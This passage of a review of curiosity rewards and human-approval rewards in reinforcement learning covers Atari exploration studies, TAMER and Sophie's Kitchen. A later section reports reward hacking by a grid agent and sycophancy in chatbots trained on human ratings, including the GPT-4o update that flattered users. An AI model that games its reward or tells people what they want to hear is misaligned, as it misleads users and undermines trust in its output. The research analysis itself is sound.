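The best-known experiments date from 2018 to 2022, and later work has mostly revised or retested them. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. The only reward was prediction error, measured on compressed descriptions of the screen. They recorded the score but didn't let the agents learn from it. They also hid the end of each game, because that signal reveals part of the task. In Breakout, for example, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, an agent whose only reward is 1 for each step it stays alive will score well.

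The curious agent outscored a randomly acting one in about three-quarters of the Atari games when it used the better of the two descriptions tested on all of them. In Breakout, for example, the pattern of remaining bricks becomes less familiar as the ball knocks out more of them, while losing the last life brings back a wall the agent has seen many times. An agent rewarded for new patterns therefore has to keep the ball in play, which also earns points. In Super Mario Bros., a curious agent discovered 11 levels.

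Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers use new sights and challenges to lead players through a game, so seeking novelty and scoring points often go together. If so, the result may not carry over to tasks that nobody designed to be interesting. Some games were exceptions. In Pong, the curious agent learned to prolong rallies instead of winning them, and in a few games, such as Ice Hockey, it could do worse than random play.

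The same study includes two small tests of the mixed reward. In the first, the agent had to cross a maze of nine rooms and received a reward of 1 only when it reached the far end. Agents with only this reward never found the goal, while agents that also had a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time.

The second test used five Atari games in which points are rare. The researchers added the curiosity reward with λ = 0.01, without tuning the weight, and trained three agents per condition for 100 million frames. The combined reward did better in four of the five games. The average score rose from 1,783 to 2,505 in Montezuma's Revenge but fell from 5,020 to 3,037 in Private Eye. In Venture, it rose from 0 to 416 with a standard error of 416, as would happen if one agent scored and the other two got nothing. Three runs are too few to settle much when they vary this widely, and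 Burda and colleagues saw no large difference between the conditions.

### Separate estimates for the two rewards

Montezuma's Revenge became the standard test of exploration because random play hardly ever scores. The player has to collect keys, avoid enemies and cross a series of rooms, and even a perfect player goes hundreds of steps between rewards. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) used the bonus described earlier, in which one network learns to copy the output of a fixed random network. The fixed network always gives the same output for the same image, so its output can be learned, whereas no model can learn to predict the next frame of static.

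They also changed how the agent combines the two rewards. Many learning agents keep a value estimate, which is a prediction of the return from the present state onwards. Because the return is a sum, the agent can learn one estimate for each reward and add them:

V = V_E + V_I

This lets the two rewards have different discount factors and different treatments of "game over". Suppose a player attempts a dangerous jump to reach a secret room. A curious player who dies loses little, apart from having to replay familiar, boring rooms. But if the curiosity return stopped at death, the agent would have a strong reason not to jump. Burda and colleagues therefore let the curiosity return continue into the next game. They stopped the score return at game over, because otherwise an agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat.

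With curiosity alone, the agents consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level, and one found 21. With both rewards, the best agent often found 22 and occasionally completed the level. On average, it scored higher than an average human player. According to Burda and colleagues, no earlier method had done better than the average human without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. Most of their training runs lasted 1.97 billion frames.

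Estimating the two returns separately helped less than expected. When both returns stopped at game over, an agent with one combined estimate did slightly better than an agent with two. Letting the curiosity return continue past game over increased the number of rooms found but left the average score about the same. The discount factor γ mattered more. A higher γ for the score improved performance, while a higher γ for curiosity hurt exploration, and an agent needs separate estimates to use a different γ for each.

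Comparing one estimate with two is also complicated because learning to predict a second kind of return can itself improve the network, so a higher score need not come from better exploration (*When should agents explore?*, 2021). Researchers still keep the two estimates separate. *Adventurer* (Liu and Liu, 2025) estimates how much better than average each action is for the score and, separately, for curiosity, then adds the two with an adjustable weight.

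In Montezuma's Revenge, the random-network bonus often spiked when the player's character lost a life or narrowly escaped an enemy. Agents trained on it tend to seek out such dangers. Forbes and colleagues report this habit under the name "dancing with skulls" and treat it as a version of the noisy-TV problem.

### From one hard game to the whole set

A method that does well in Montezuma's Revenge may suit only games of that kind. In 2020, Adrien Ali Taïga and colleagues compared several curiosity bonuses across the Atari set under the same conditions. The bonuses raised scores in Montezuma's Revenge, but in the other hard exploration games they did not do meaningfully better than ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent usually takes the action it thinks best and occasionally takes a random one. The bonuses also had no consistent advantage across the whole set.

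Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, found much the same with random network distillation in 61 games. They trained at least five agents per method in each game and calculated the probability that a randomly chosen agent with the bonus would outscore one without it, counting a tie as half. The probability was 0.49, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.52. An agent with the bonus was therefore about as likely to score lower than one without it as to score higher.

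The bonus had large effects in both directions on individual games, which the average does not show. In Venture, it raised the mean score from 102 to 1,150. In James Bond, it cut the score from 13,416 to 3,972, and in Elevator Action from 45,704 to 9,778. An agent can easily find points in these last two games without any bonus, and theory predicts this kind of damage when the bonus's weight is too large for the task.

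One response is to train with several weights at once. Never Give Up, an agent that Adrià Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2020, learns a family of policies in one network. Each policy has its own λ and γ, and one has λ = 0, so it pursues only the score. The curious policies collect experience in places that the score-seeking policy would not have reached, and all the policies learn from it. Agent57, from the same group and year, adds separate value estimates for the two rewards and a mechanism that learns which policies to run at each stage of training. It was the first program to beat the standard human score in all 57 games of the usual benchmark.

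Agent57 combines many techniques and used an enormous amount of training, so its record alone doesn't show how much the varied weights contributed. Such systems are also hard to check independently. For *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) rebuilt Never Give Up from its description because there was no official code. Their version scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge after 50 million steps. They stopped early because the method needs days of training, so the result is weak evidence against it, but it does suggest that the method learns slowly.

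### Making the score a constraint

Chen and colleagues take a different approach, called Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO). Let J_E(π) be the return in game points that a policy π can expect, and J_mix(π) its expected return under the mixed reward. Their aim is to

maximise J_mix(π), subject to J_E(π) = the highest possible J_E

The constraint allows only policies that earn as much task reward as the best task-only policy. Among these, the agent should choose the one that collects the most curiosity reward.

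Nobody knows the highest possible score in advance, so EIPO trains a second policy on the score alone and uses its performance as the standard. The mixed policy trains on

(1 + α) r_E + r_I

where the multiplier α is zero or more. Dividing by 1 + α shows that the effective weight on curiosity is 1/(1 + α). Chen and colleagues start α at 0.5, which makes that weight about 0.67. If α rises to 4, the weight falls to 0.2. The update rule is

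α ← α − β [J_E(mixed policy) − J_E(task-only policy)]

where β is a small step size. If the mixed policy earns fewer points than the task-only policy, the bracket is negative and α goes up, which reduces the influence of curiosity. If the mixed policy earns more, α goes down. While neither has scored, the bracket is zero and nothing pushes curiosity down. Training repeats these steps:

1. The mixed policy plays, and the task-only policy learns from its games. It can therefore profit from anything that curiosity has found.
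2. When progress stalls, the policies swap roles. The task-only policy plays, and the mixed policy learns from those games.
3. When progress stalls again, the algorithm estimates the difference in their scores, adjusts α and returns to the first step.

Only one policy plays at a time, which saves data. But the mathematics that lets one policy learn from the other's games depends on the two behaving similarly. The original guarantee also weakens in practice, because the mixed policy is now measured against a task-only policy that is still learning. If the task-only policy is poor, the mixed policy can match it and still score far below the best possible.

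Chen and colleagues first tested EIPO in a small maze with a reward at the top. Objects in a bottom corridor moved to new random places at the start of each episode, which kept the curiosity bonus high there. Agents trained on the plain sum of reward and bonus got distracted and did worse than agents with no bonus, while EIPO did best. Its α fell for about the first 500,000 steps, levelled off as the agent began to find the reward, and rose after about a million steps.

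Across the 61 games, an EIPO agent had a 0.65 probability of outscoring an agent trained on the score alone, compared with 0.49 for the plain sum. Chen and colleagues also tested simpler remedies. One rescaled the game's points to a standard size, and each of the others added a further change to that. The mean scores in three games show how differently the methods can behave:

| Training method | Montezuma's Revenge | James Bond | Elevator Action |
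|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.2 | 13,416 | 45,704 |
| Plain sum | 2,280 | 3,972 | 9,778 |
| Sum with rescaled points | 2,500 | 13,474 | 12,121 |
| Rescaled points, bonus fades on a schedule | 2,217 | 12,322 | 19,251 |
| Rescaled points, two policies kept similar, no constraint | 0 | 14,996 | 42,557 |
| EIPO | 2,485 | 15,352 | 48,303 |

Chen and colleagues mainly contrast Montezuma's Revenge, where the plain bonus helps, with James Bond, where it hurts. But rescaling the points recovers nearly all the loss in James Bond and keeps the gain in Montezuma's Revenge. Dividing r_E by a number has the same effect on the best policy as multiplying λ by that number, so rescaling effectively gives each game its own mixing weight. Elevator Action is better evidence for the constraint, because rescaling recovers little of the loss there, while EIPO scores slightly above the agent with no bonus. Keeping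 two policies without the constraint also works in Elevator Action but fails completely in Montezuma's Revenge.

EIPO is less impressive in the 30 games where the plain bonus already beat score-only training. It averaged 436 times the score-only agent's score there, compared with 385 times for the plain sum, but these averages depend almost entirely on Montezuma's Revenge. The score-only agent earned 0.2 points in that game, so a score of 2,280 is 11,400 times as high and alone adds 380 to a 30-game average. The medians, which are more informative, are 1.13 for EIPO and 1.22 for the plain sum, with overlapping confidence intervals. EIPO's main benefit is therefore that it prevents large losses in games where curiosity isn't needed.

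Chen and colleagues also tested whether tuning λ could match EIPO. They tried five weights for the plain sum in each of six games, and none worked consistently. A weight that made the two rewards about equal in size helped in James Bond but hurt in Yars' Revenge. EIPO did better than the tuned sums, which suggests that the best weight changes during training. EIPO's weighting usually shifted towards the score over time, but in Carnival the agent's score jumped late in training as α fell and curiosity gained influence. A schedule that always fades the bonus would not have increased curiosity's influence at that stage.

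EIPO's performance still depends on which curiosity bonus it uses. Its gains were less consistent with an older prediction-error bonus and the same settings. In the racing game Enduro, where that bonus conflicted strongly with the score, EIPO could not switch curiosity off completely and did poorly.

### Tests with a noisy television

Burda and colleagues did not see the noisy-TV problem in their ordinary games, so in the large-scale study they added a television to the nine-room maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. The television drastically slowed learning with the prediction-error bonus, although some agents eventually learned to reach the goal consistently.

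The newest tests compare remedies directly. Hou and colleagues propose Learning Progress Monitoring, which uses two networks. The first predicts the next observation. The second estimates the error the first would have made in the same situation before its latest update. The reward is this estimate minus the first network's current error, both on a logarithmic scale. The design resembles Schmidhuber's from 1991, in which a second module also estimated the reliability of the first, but the new design works with camera images.

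Their simplest test used pictures of handwritten digits. A picture of a 0 was always followed by the same picture, which a model can learn to predict, while a picture of a 1 was followed by a random digit from 2 to 9, which it can't. A good curiosity reward should fade for both. The learning-progress reward did so after about 150 steps. A rival method that estimates the amount of noise and subtracts it took about 400 steps, and until then it gave different rewards for the two sequences. Another rival, which rewards distance from earlier observations, kept giving the random sequence a higher reward.

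In a three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit, Hou and colleagues compared exploration without noise, with a wall of random pixels, and with an idle action that replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. The learning-progress method reached the most places in both noisy versions, 1,434 with the wall and 1,340 with the photographs. Without noise, the distance-based method was slightly ahead.

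A version of Mountain Car shows more clearly that resistance to noise can have a drawback. Hou and colleagues divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 regions and counted how many each method visited. They then added an action that froze the car and displayed random numbers.

| Curiosity reward | Regions visited without noise | Regions visited with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
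| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Prediction error on features the agent can control | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |

Noise reduced exploration least for learning progress, but four of the other six methods explored more than it did when there was no noise. With noise, the results for learning progress and disagreement also overlap, given the spread over five runs. Random network distillation lost more than a third of its coverage even though its prediction problem always has a right answer, so a learnable problem evidently doesn't make an agent immune to a stream of new images.

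These two experiments measured exploration alone. To test the mixed reward, Hou and colleagues used Atari games and added idle actions that replaced the screen with a random photograph. Learning progress performed best in four of six comparisons, and its score in Space Invaders fell by only 3.9% when the photographs appeared. The score of the method that had done best in the normal version of that game fell to zero. In Montezuma's Revenge, learning progress reached a meaningful score within 20 million steps, while random network distillation took 50 million.

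Better estimates may not remove the whole problem. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) studies the policies that would exactly maximise various curiosity rewards, without running any game. The agent can either inspect a machine to find out whether its alarm will ever ring, or play with a display whose random behaviour it already understands. Under a reward for surprise, the best policy always chooses the display. Rewards based on visit counts or empowerment can also favour the display, although the agent learns nothing new about the machine from its digits or colours.

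### Choosing the weight since 2025

Recent comparisons use more runs than the early ones and suggest that some older baselines had poorly chosen bonus weights. Forbes and colleagues (2025) ran most methods 20 times in Montezuma's Revenge. Their phased-in correction outperformed plain random network distillation (p = 0.038). They gave the plain bonus a weight of λ = 1, taken from earlier work. However, their own method learned faster with a starting weight of 0.5 than with 1, so the plain bonus might also have done better with a smaller weight.

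The fading bonus in that study supports the same conclusion. It did well at first, while its weight was falling from 1, but scores dropped rapidly as the weight approached zero and never recovered. Forbes and colleagues think the weight happened to pass through better values as it fell. This would explain why a fading bonus can look promising in a short experiment but disappointing in a longer one.

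Researchers still usually fix the weight in advance and tune it by hand, according to *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which proposes adapting it automatically. The margin for error can be small. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026), the best weight tested was 0.03, and raising it to 0.1 made performance collapse with both network designs in the settings where the bonus had helped most. These weights can't be compared directly with the weight of 1 in Montezuma's Revenge because the bonuses are on different scales.

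In the same experiments, when there was a penalty, the agents without a bonus never reached the goal in 20 million steps, while those with a bonus reached it within the first few thousand steps. One of the two bonuses was only about 0.3 times the size of the penalty, so it can't have worked by outweighing the penalty. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* attributes the failure to a lack of experience, because the agents without a bonus had stopped trying the actions that would have shown them the goal.

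## Experiments with approval given by people

A person who judges an agent may get bored, make mistakes or raise their standards as the agent improves, whereas a points counter applies the same rule to every action. When a person supplies r_E, the designer can therefore no longer assume that it describes the task correctly. The best-known experiments use approval alone or combine it with a task score. None includes a curiosity reward, so they show how approval behaves when added to another reward but not how it interacts with curiosity.

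### Predicting what a trainer will approve

Knox and Stone (2008) proposed *TAMER* (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a simple way for an agent to learn from a person's judgments. A trainer watches the agent and signals approval or disapproval, for example with two buttons. A program uses these signals to learn a model, Ĥ(s, a), that predicts how the trainer would rate action a in state s. The agent then chooses the action with the highest predicted rating. People take a moment to react, so in fast tasks the program spreads each signal over the last few actions.

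The agent doesn't add up future approval, which amounts to setting γ to 0. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, explain why this can work. A chess program that learns only from wins and losses gets no reward until the game ends, and then has to work out which moves mattered. A teacher can object to a bad move at once because they already have some idea of where it leads. Approval is therefore closer to an estimate of an action's long-term value than to a reward for a single step.

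In Tetris, TAMER agents cleared more than 50 lines on average by their third game, about ten times sooner than the best agents that learned without a trainer. This advantage may not last, as in Mountain Car, the task with the underpowered car. Agents trained there by 19 people did much better in the first episodes than agents that learned from the task's own reward, but with more practice many of the reward-trained agents overtook them. Knox and Stone describe human feedback as rich in information but flawed. They consider task reward flawless, because they use it to define success, but poor in information.

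In other uses of TAMER, the trainer's approval defines success. *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* reports teaching a physical robot different behaviours by changing only the feedback and how the trainer moved around the robot. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to tasks with high-dimensional states. If nobody has written down a separate task reward, there is no standard for identifying the trainer's mistakes.

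### Four ways to use approval alongside a task reward

In 2010, Knox and Stone took approval models from two trainers, one average and one the best of the 19, and tried eight ways of using them to help an agent that was also learning from the task reward. The base learner was SARSA, which estimates Q(s, a), the return it can expect after taking action a in state s and then continuing to behave as it currently does. Four of the eight methods did well enough for a second round of tests, which Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, ran on Mountain Car and on cart pole, where the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Here β is the weight on approval:

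| Method | What it does | Mountain Car | Cart pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Adds βĤ to the task reward | Better than SARSA alone | No significant change |
| Q augmentation | Adds βĤ to Q whenever the agent uses it | Better than SARSA alone | Better, but less than the two below |
| Action biasing | Adds βĤ to Q only when choosing an action | Among the two best | Among the two best |
| Control sharing | Lets Ĥ choose the action with probability β | Among the two best | Among the two best |

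The first method, the mixed reward with approval as the extra term, was the weakest of the four. Action biasing and control sharing earned more total reward and performed better at the end of the run than either SARSA alone or the approval model alone. They also worked over a wider range of β. Knox and Stone conclude that approval helps most when it directly affects which action the agent takes, and does worse the more it alters what the agent learns about the value of its actions.

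The corridor from earlier shows the difference. Suppose the robot has learned the task with γ = 0.9. In room 2, going right is worth 9, and staying one step first is worth 8.1. A trainer now mistakenly approves of staying in room 2, and the weighted approval is 2. If the program adds this to the reward, staying there forever is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. The mistake also affects room 3, where the trainer gave no feedback. Entering room 4 from there is worth 10, but going back to room 2 is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18, so the robot turns around one step from the goal.

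With action biasing, the robot in room 3 goes straight into room 4. In room 2 it compares 8.1 + 2 = 10.1 for staying with 9 for going right, so at first it stays. But staying earns no task reward, so SARSA's estimate for it falls until going right has the higher total. The trainer's mistake delays the robot by a few steps and doesn't change its estimates for the other rooms.

In the 2010 experiments, reward shaping was the only one of the eight methods that consistently improved final performance when the learner started with optimistic estimates. Like the fading curiosity bonuses, it shrank over time. Its weight fell by 2% after each episode, leaving about 13% of the original weight after 100 episodes and almost nothing after 500.

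In Mountain Car the agent loses a point at every step, so a starting estimate of 0 is too high for every action, and trying an action can only lower its estimate. The agent tried the approved actions first, so their estimates soon fell below those of the actions it hadn't tried. Starting all estimates at about −120 avoided this, and nearly every method then did better.

Knox and Stone also used approval for potential-based shaping, a form of extra reward that can't change the optimal policy. They set each state's potential to the highest rating that Ĥ gave any action there. This method had less influence than any of the other seven. They suggest that trainers' feedback shows which action is better in a given state but gives little information about which states are better, although the trainers may also have adapted to TAMER, which uses only the first kind of information.

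These experiments used finished approval models, so the trainer couldn't respond to what the combined agent did. In 2012 Knox and Stone let the trainer give feedback while the agent learned. The program raised β in situations similar to those with recent feedback and let it decay elsewhere. With a maximum β of 100, for instance, a situation very close to recent training might get 90 and a distant one 5. Agents trained this way did better than SARSA alone, but each condition had only three runs, too few for statistical significance, and one of the authors did the training. Both tasks were simple and had a correct score available. The experiments are good evidence that approval can speed up learning of a known task, but they don't test what happens when the trainer's goal differs from the one the score measures.

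### Praise and guidance in Sophie's Kitchen

The trainers in these studies could only press buttons, and the programs treated each press as a rating of something the agent had just done. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) tested that assumption in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* by asking 18 people to teach Sophie, a simulated robot, to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. The kitchen had about 10,000 possible states. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, ended the attempt with a reward of −1.

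The teacher could send a reward between −1 and 1 at any moment by dragging the mouse. Teachers could also attach a reward to an object by clicking on it, but the learning program treated all rewards alike. The researchers told teachers they could give Sophie feedback but not instructions. All but one teacher succeeded in teaching the task.

Many teachers tried to tell Sophie what to do anyway. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded the empty bowl or the empty tray while it was still on the shelf. Sophie had done nothing with these objects that deserved praise, so Thomaz and colleagues interpreted the rewards as suggestions to pick them up. Eight teachers gave fewer than half of their object rewards to the last object Sophie had used. A standard learning program treats such a suggestion as feedback on its last action. If Sophie has just turned towards the shelf and the teacher rewards the bowl, the program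 credits the turn.

The feedback was also mostly positive, with praise making up 69.8% of rewards on average. Most teachers gave more praise than blame even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still doing badly. Some said in interviews that they thought she would learn better from praise. Teachers may also have given less blame because it seemed to have no effect, as the program showed no immediate reaction to it.

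In an experiment by Thomaz and colleagues, the number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training, apparently because people gave more once they saw that it was working. The researchers had expected feedback to decline as the teachers got used to the task. The experiment gives no reason to expect praise to fade with repetition the way a count-based curiosity bonus does.

Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, then changed the program so that teachers could give guidance, and found significant improvements on several measures of learning in a second group of users. The changed program treats a suggestion as guidance, whereas adding it to the other rewards would have made it a reward for the previous action. In both studies the researchers chose the goal and could see whether the cake got baked, so neither study shows what would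 happen if a teacher's goal were confused or harmful.

### How praise can create a loop

A tendency to praise can also stop an agent from finishing its task. Suppose a dog has to walk along a path of five steps into a house, where the training session ends. The owner gives a reward of 1 for each step towards the house, including the last one, and nothing for a step back. The dog is now one step from the door. Going in is worth 1. If it steps back, steps forward again for another reward, and repeats this forever, its return is

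0 + γ + 0 + γ³ + 0 + γ⁵ + … = γ/(1 − γ²)

With γ = 0.9, the loop is worth 0.9/0.19 ≈ 4.74, so a dog that maximises reward never enters the house. The loop is worth more than finishing whenever γ is above about 0.618. At γ = 0.5, the loop is worth only 0.67, and the dog goes in.

Adding a task reward doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If reaching the house is worth 10 and β is the weight on praise, going in is worth 10 + β and the loop is worth 4.74β. The loop is worth more once β exceeds about 2.7. At γ = 0.99, a weight of about 0.21 is enough. The same calculation applies to the noisy television, except that here the repeated reward comes from a well-meaning teacher rather than from static.

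Knox and Stone call this the problem of "positive circuits" in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012). They found that agents learning from human reward in tasks that end at a goal need a low γ to do what the trainer intended. Earlier researchers had mostly used low values without explaining why. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014), they report that γ is rarely below 0.9 when a program computes the reward, but that studies with human trainers had used values such as 0.7 and 0.75, and that TAMER uses 0. One study used 0.99, but its steps lasted 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for about 13% of an immediate one.

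With a low γ, the agent can't plan ahead and depends on the trainer to judge every step. The owner could instead punish backward steps. With γ = 0.9, a penalty above 0.71 makes the loop worth less than going in, but trainers who prefer praise may not give it.

As another remedy, Knox and Stone tested letting the task continue after the agent reaches the goal. Suppose the dog returns to the start of the path as soon as it enters the house and keeps collecting rewards. If it keeps going in, every step earns 1, for a return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The loop still earns a reward only on every second step, for a return of 4.74. In their user studies, this change reduced the problem in simple tasks and sometimes removed it, and agents could then learn successfully with a high γ. But when an agent updated its estimates mostly for states close to its current one, as it might have to in a large world,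 the trainers' positive bias caused problems even in continuing tasks.

### Approval as a message

The dog's owner has done nothing unreasonable, since every reward was for a correct step. The fault is in treating the rewards as something to collect. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, compare two ways of learning from them. A reward-maximising learner looks for the behaviour that will bring the most reward. A learner that treats feedback as a message asks which behaviour the teacher is trying to teach, and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

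P(target behaviour | feedback) ∝ P(feedback | target behaviour) × P(target behaviour)

Suppose the learner initially thinks the teacher is equally likely to want it to go left or right. It also assumes that teachers praise correct actions 90% of the time and wrong ones 10% of the time. One word of praise for going left makes "left" nine times as likely as "right" to be what the teacher wants, and a second makes it 81 times as likely. The learner then goes left because that seems to be what the teacher wants, and it has little reason to step back and repeat the move for more praise.

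The two accounts predict different feedback from teachers. A teacher who thinks of rewards as incentives should avoid positive loops, or remove them when the learner starts to exploit them, while a teacher who is sending messages has no reason to do so. Ho and colleagues ran three sets of experiments in which people trained virtual dogs. People responded to single actions in the first set, taught a dog programmed to improve over time in the second, and taught learning programs in the third. Some of these programs maximised reward and others treated feedback as a message. Across all three sets, people were strongly inclined to use reward and punishment as messages. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* had already reported two experiments with the same result.

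This casts doubt on the form of the mixed reward when r_E comes from a person. The sum r_E + λr_I lets the agent trade praise for novelty. If praise is a message about the right action, doubling it should make the agent surer of what the teacher wants, not more willing to give up other things to get it. The same problem arises in the comparison with children. Ho and colleagues use the example of a two-year-old who gets candy for using the toilet, and who might conclude either that this is the right thing to do or that it is a good way to get candy. Their experiments show how adults teach, but not which conclusion children draw.

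### When the person who approves is absent

A caregiver can't watch a child all the time, and an agent that depends on approval has the same difficulty when nobody is there to give it. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, propose that the learner builds a model of the caregiver's rewards and uses its predictions once the caregiver has gone. The total reward is

U = R_e + P·R_s + (1 − P)·R_i

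where R_e is the reward from the environment, R_s the caregiver's reward and R_i the predicted one. P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise. R_i comes from inside the agent, but it isn't a curiosity reward. It stands in for an approval signal, as the learned reward model does in RLHF.

The test used a 5 × 5 grid with three obstacles and a green target square, all placed at random. Each step forward reduced the agent's reward by 0.045, and the caregiver, a program, gave 0.4 when the agent reached the target. After 6,000 episodes the caregiver was removed, and an ordinary agent quickly stopped going to the target. This was sensible given its reward, because a route with four forward steps had earned 0.4 − 0.18 = 0.22, ignoring discounting, but now earned −0.18, while turning on the spot carried no penalty.

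After the caregiver left, agents with a learned model of the caregiver's reward kept reaching the target as often as agents whose caregiver stayed. They could also use the model to learn new layouts. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained agents in grids with one obstacle, then removed the caregiver and moved the agents to grids with five. Agents that kept learning from predicted rewards did significantly better than agents that stopped learning. They did not differ significantly in score from agents that still received the caregiver's true rewards, although a test with ten runs per group could miss a modest difference.

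The method can work because predicting a reward is easier than finding a good policy. The model only has to recognise that a step reaches the target, while the policy has to find a route there. In another experiment, the caregiver rewarded the agent when a second player reached the target, which required the agent to move a boulder out of that player's way. The agent kept helping after the caregiver left. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner note that a human caregiver might more naturally praise the agent for moving the boulder. A simple learner would then treat moving boulders as the goal, much as Sophie's program wrongly treated suggestions as ratings.

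The results were worse when the model was incomplete. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained it on one-twelfth of the usual data and then removed the caregiver. With further training, the agent's predicted reward rose, but it reached the target less often. It had learned to move in loops that the model wrongly rated as rewarding, and nothing in the agent's remaining rewards could reveal the mistake. This is reward hacking, and it resembles the dog's loop, except that no caregiver had ever praised these movements.

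More feedback fixed this, since each doubling of the data cut the model's error about tenfold. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that a learner is ready for independence when the improvement to its model from one more piece of feedback would no longer be worth the caregiver's effort. That depends on whether the learner can get feedback where its model is weak, which is one reason to build robots that choose when to ask a teacher.

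The study didn't include curiosity, and the effect of adding it is unclear. A novelty bonus draws an agent towards unfamiliar situations, where its approval model is most likely to be wrong. This could bring useful corrections while the caregiver is present, but it could also help the agent find and exploit the model's errors once the caregiver is gone. The programmed caregiver was never mistaken or inconsistent, so the experiment tests whether a learner can retain correct values, not whether people would supply them.

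### Approval at the scale of a chatbot

The largest body of evidence on approval as a reward comes from chatbots, because companies train them on the judgments of many people. This training often makes a model sycophantic, meaning that it tells people what they want to hear even when that is wrong or bad for them. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found sycophancy in five AI assistants across four kinds of writing task (*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, 2023). They also found that, in the human comparisons used in training, agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred.

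A slight preference among raters can become a strong one in the trained model. Suppose raters choose an agreeable answer over a frank one 55% of the time. The usual formula for turning comparisons into rewards gives the agreeable answer an advantage of ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.20. A model that maximised this reward alone would always choose the agreeable answer. In practice, training also penalises the model for moving away from its starting behaviour. With a penalty weight of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by e^(0.20/0.1), or about 7.4. A model that began by giving each answer half the time would end up giving the agreeable one 88% of the time.

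OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model for this reason in 2025. It released the update on 25 April and began to reverse it on 28 April. In two public accounts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company said the model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believed that the update's combined changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

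This is a mixing problem of the kind described earlier, with several extrinsic rewards in the sum. Suppose the main reward is 0.15 higher for the frank answer and the users' ratings are 0.20 higher for the agreeable one. The frank answer has the higher total reward when the weight on the users' ratings is below 0.75, and the agreeable answer does when it is above 0.75, so changing the weight alone can reverse the model's behaviour.

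OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The model did well on standard evaluations, and users who tried it in a small test seemed to like it, though such a test can't detect a fault that makes users like a model more. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy and gave more weight to the positive results.

The episode is weaker evidence about causes than a controlled experiment, because the update included several changes and OpenAI did not publish a comparison that isolated the new reward. Sharma and colleagues also found sycophancy in a model before reinforcement learning began, and only some forms of it increased during that stage, so approval can't be the only source.

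Measurements of sycophancy from 2025 depend heavily on how it is defined. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) challenged three leading models on their answers to mathematical and medical questions. It counted a change of answer as sycophantic and found one in 58% of cases. In most of these, the model changed a wrong answer to a right one. It gave up a right answer in about 15% of cases, which is more worrying. The models' makers have since replaced them.

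Myra Cheng and colleagues studied personal advice in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). Eleven models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, a sycophantic model made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict. Yet they rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Collecting more of these ratings wouldn't fix a reward model trained on them, because people rated the wrong answers more highly. Extra feedback helped in Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's grid because the caregiver always rewarded the right thing.

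## Robots and simulated infants with a caregiver

Researchers in developmental robotics try to reproduce the situation of a child exploring with an adult nearby. *Shared worlds, shared minds* argues that AI should learn with people involved, because people learn by themselves but seldom in isolation, exploring within relationships such as that of parent and child. In most of the experiments below, the caregiver is also a program, and what it does for the learner varies widely.

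An adult who rolls a ball back whenever an infant points at it is part of the world the infant explores. An adult who shows the infant how to throw is a teacher, and one who praises the throw is a source of reward. Only the praise counts as r_E in the mixed reward. A responsive adult changes how much r_I the infant can collect, and a demonstration provides data, such as a movement to copy or a result to aim for. Curiosity and a caregiver can therefore work well together in an experiment that doesn't test a mixed reward.

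Defenders of the combination often claim that curiosity and guidance strengthen each other, which is more than saying that both help. If P is the learner's performance, the claim is

P(both) − P(curiosity only) > P(guidance only) − P(neither)

In other words, guidance must help a curious learner more than it helps an incurious one. Testing this requires comparing curious and incurious learners, each with and without guidance, and few of these experiments include all four groups.

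### The caregiver as part of the world

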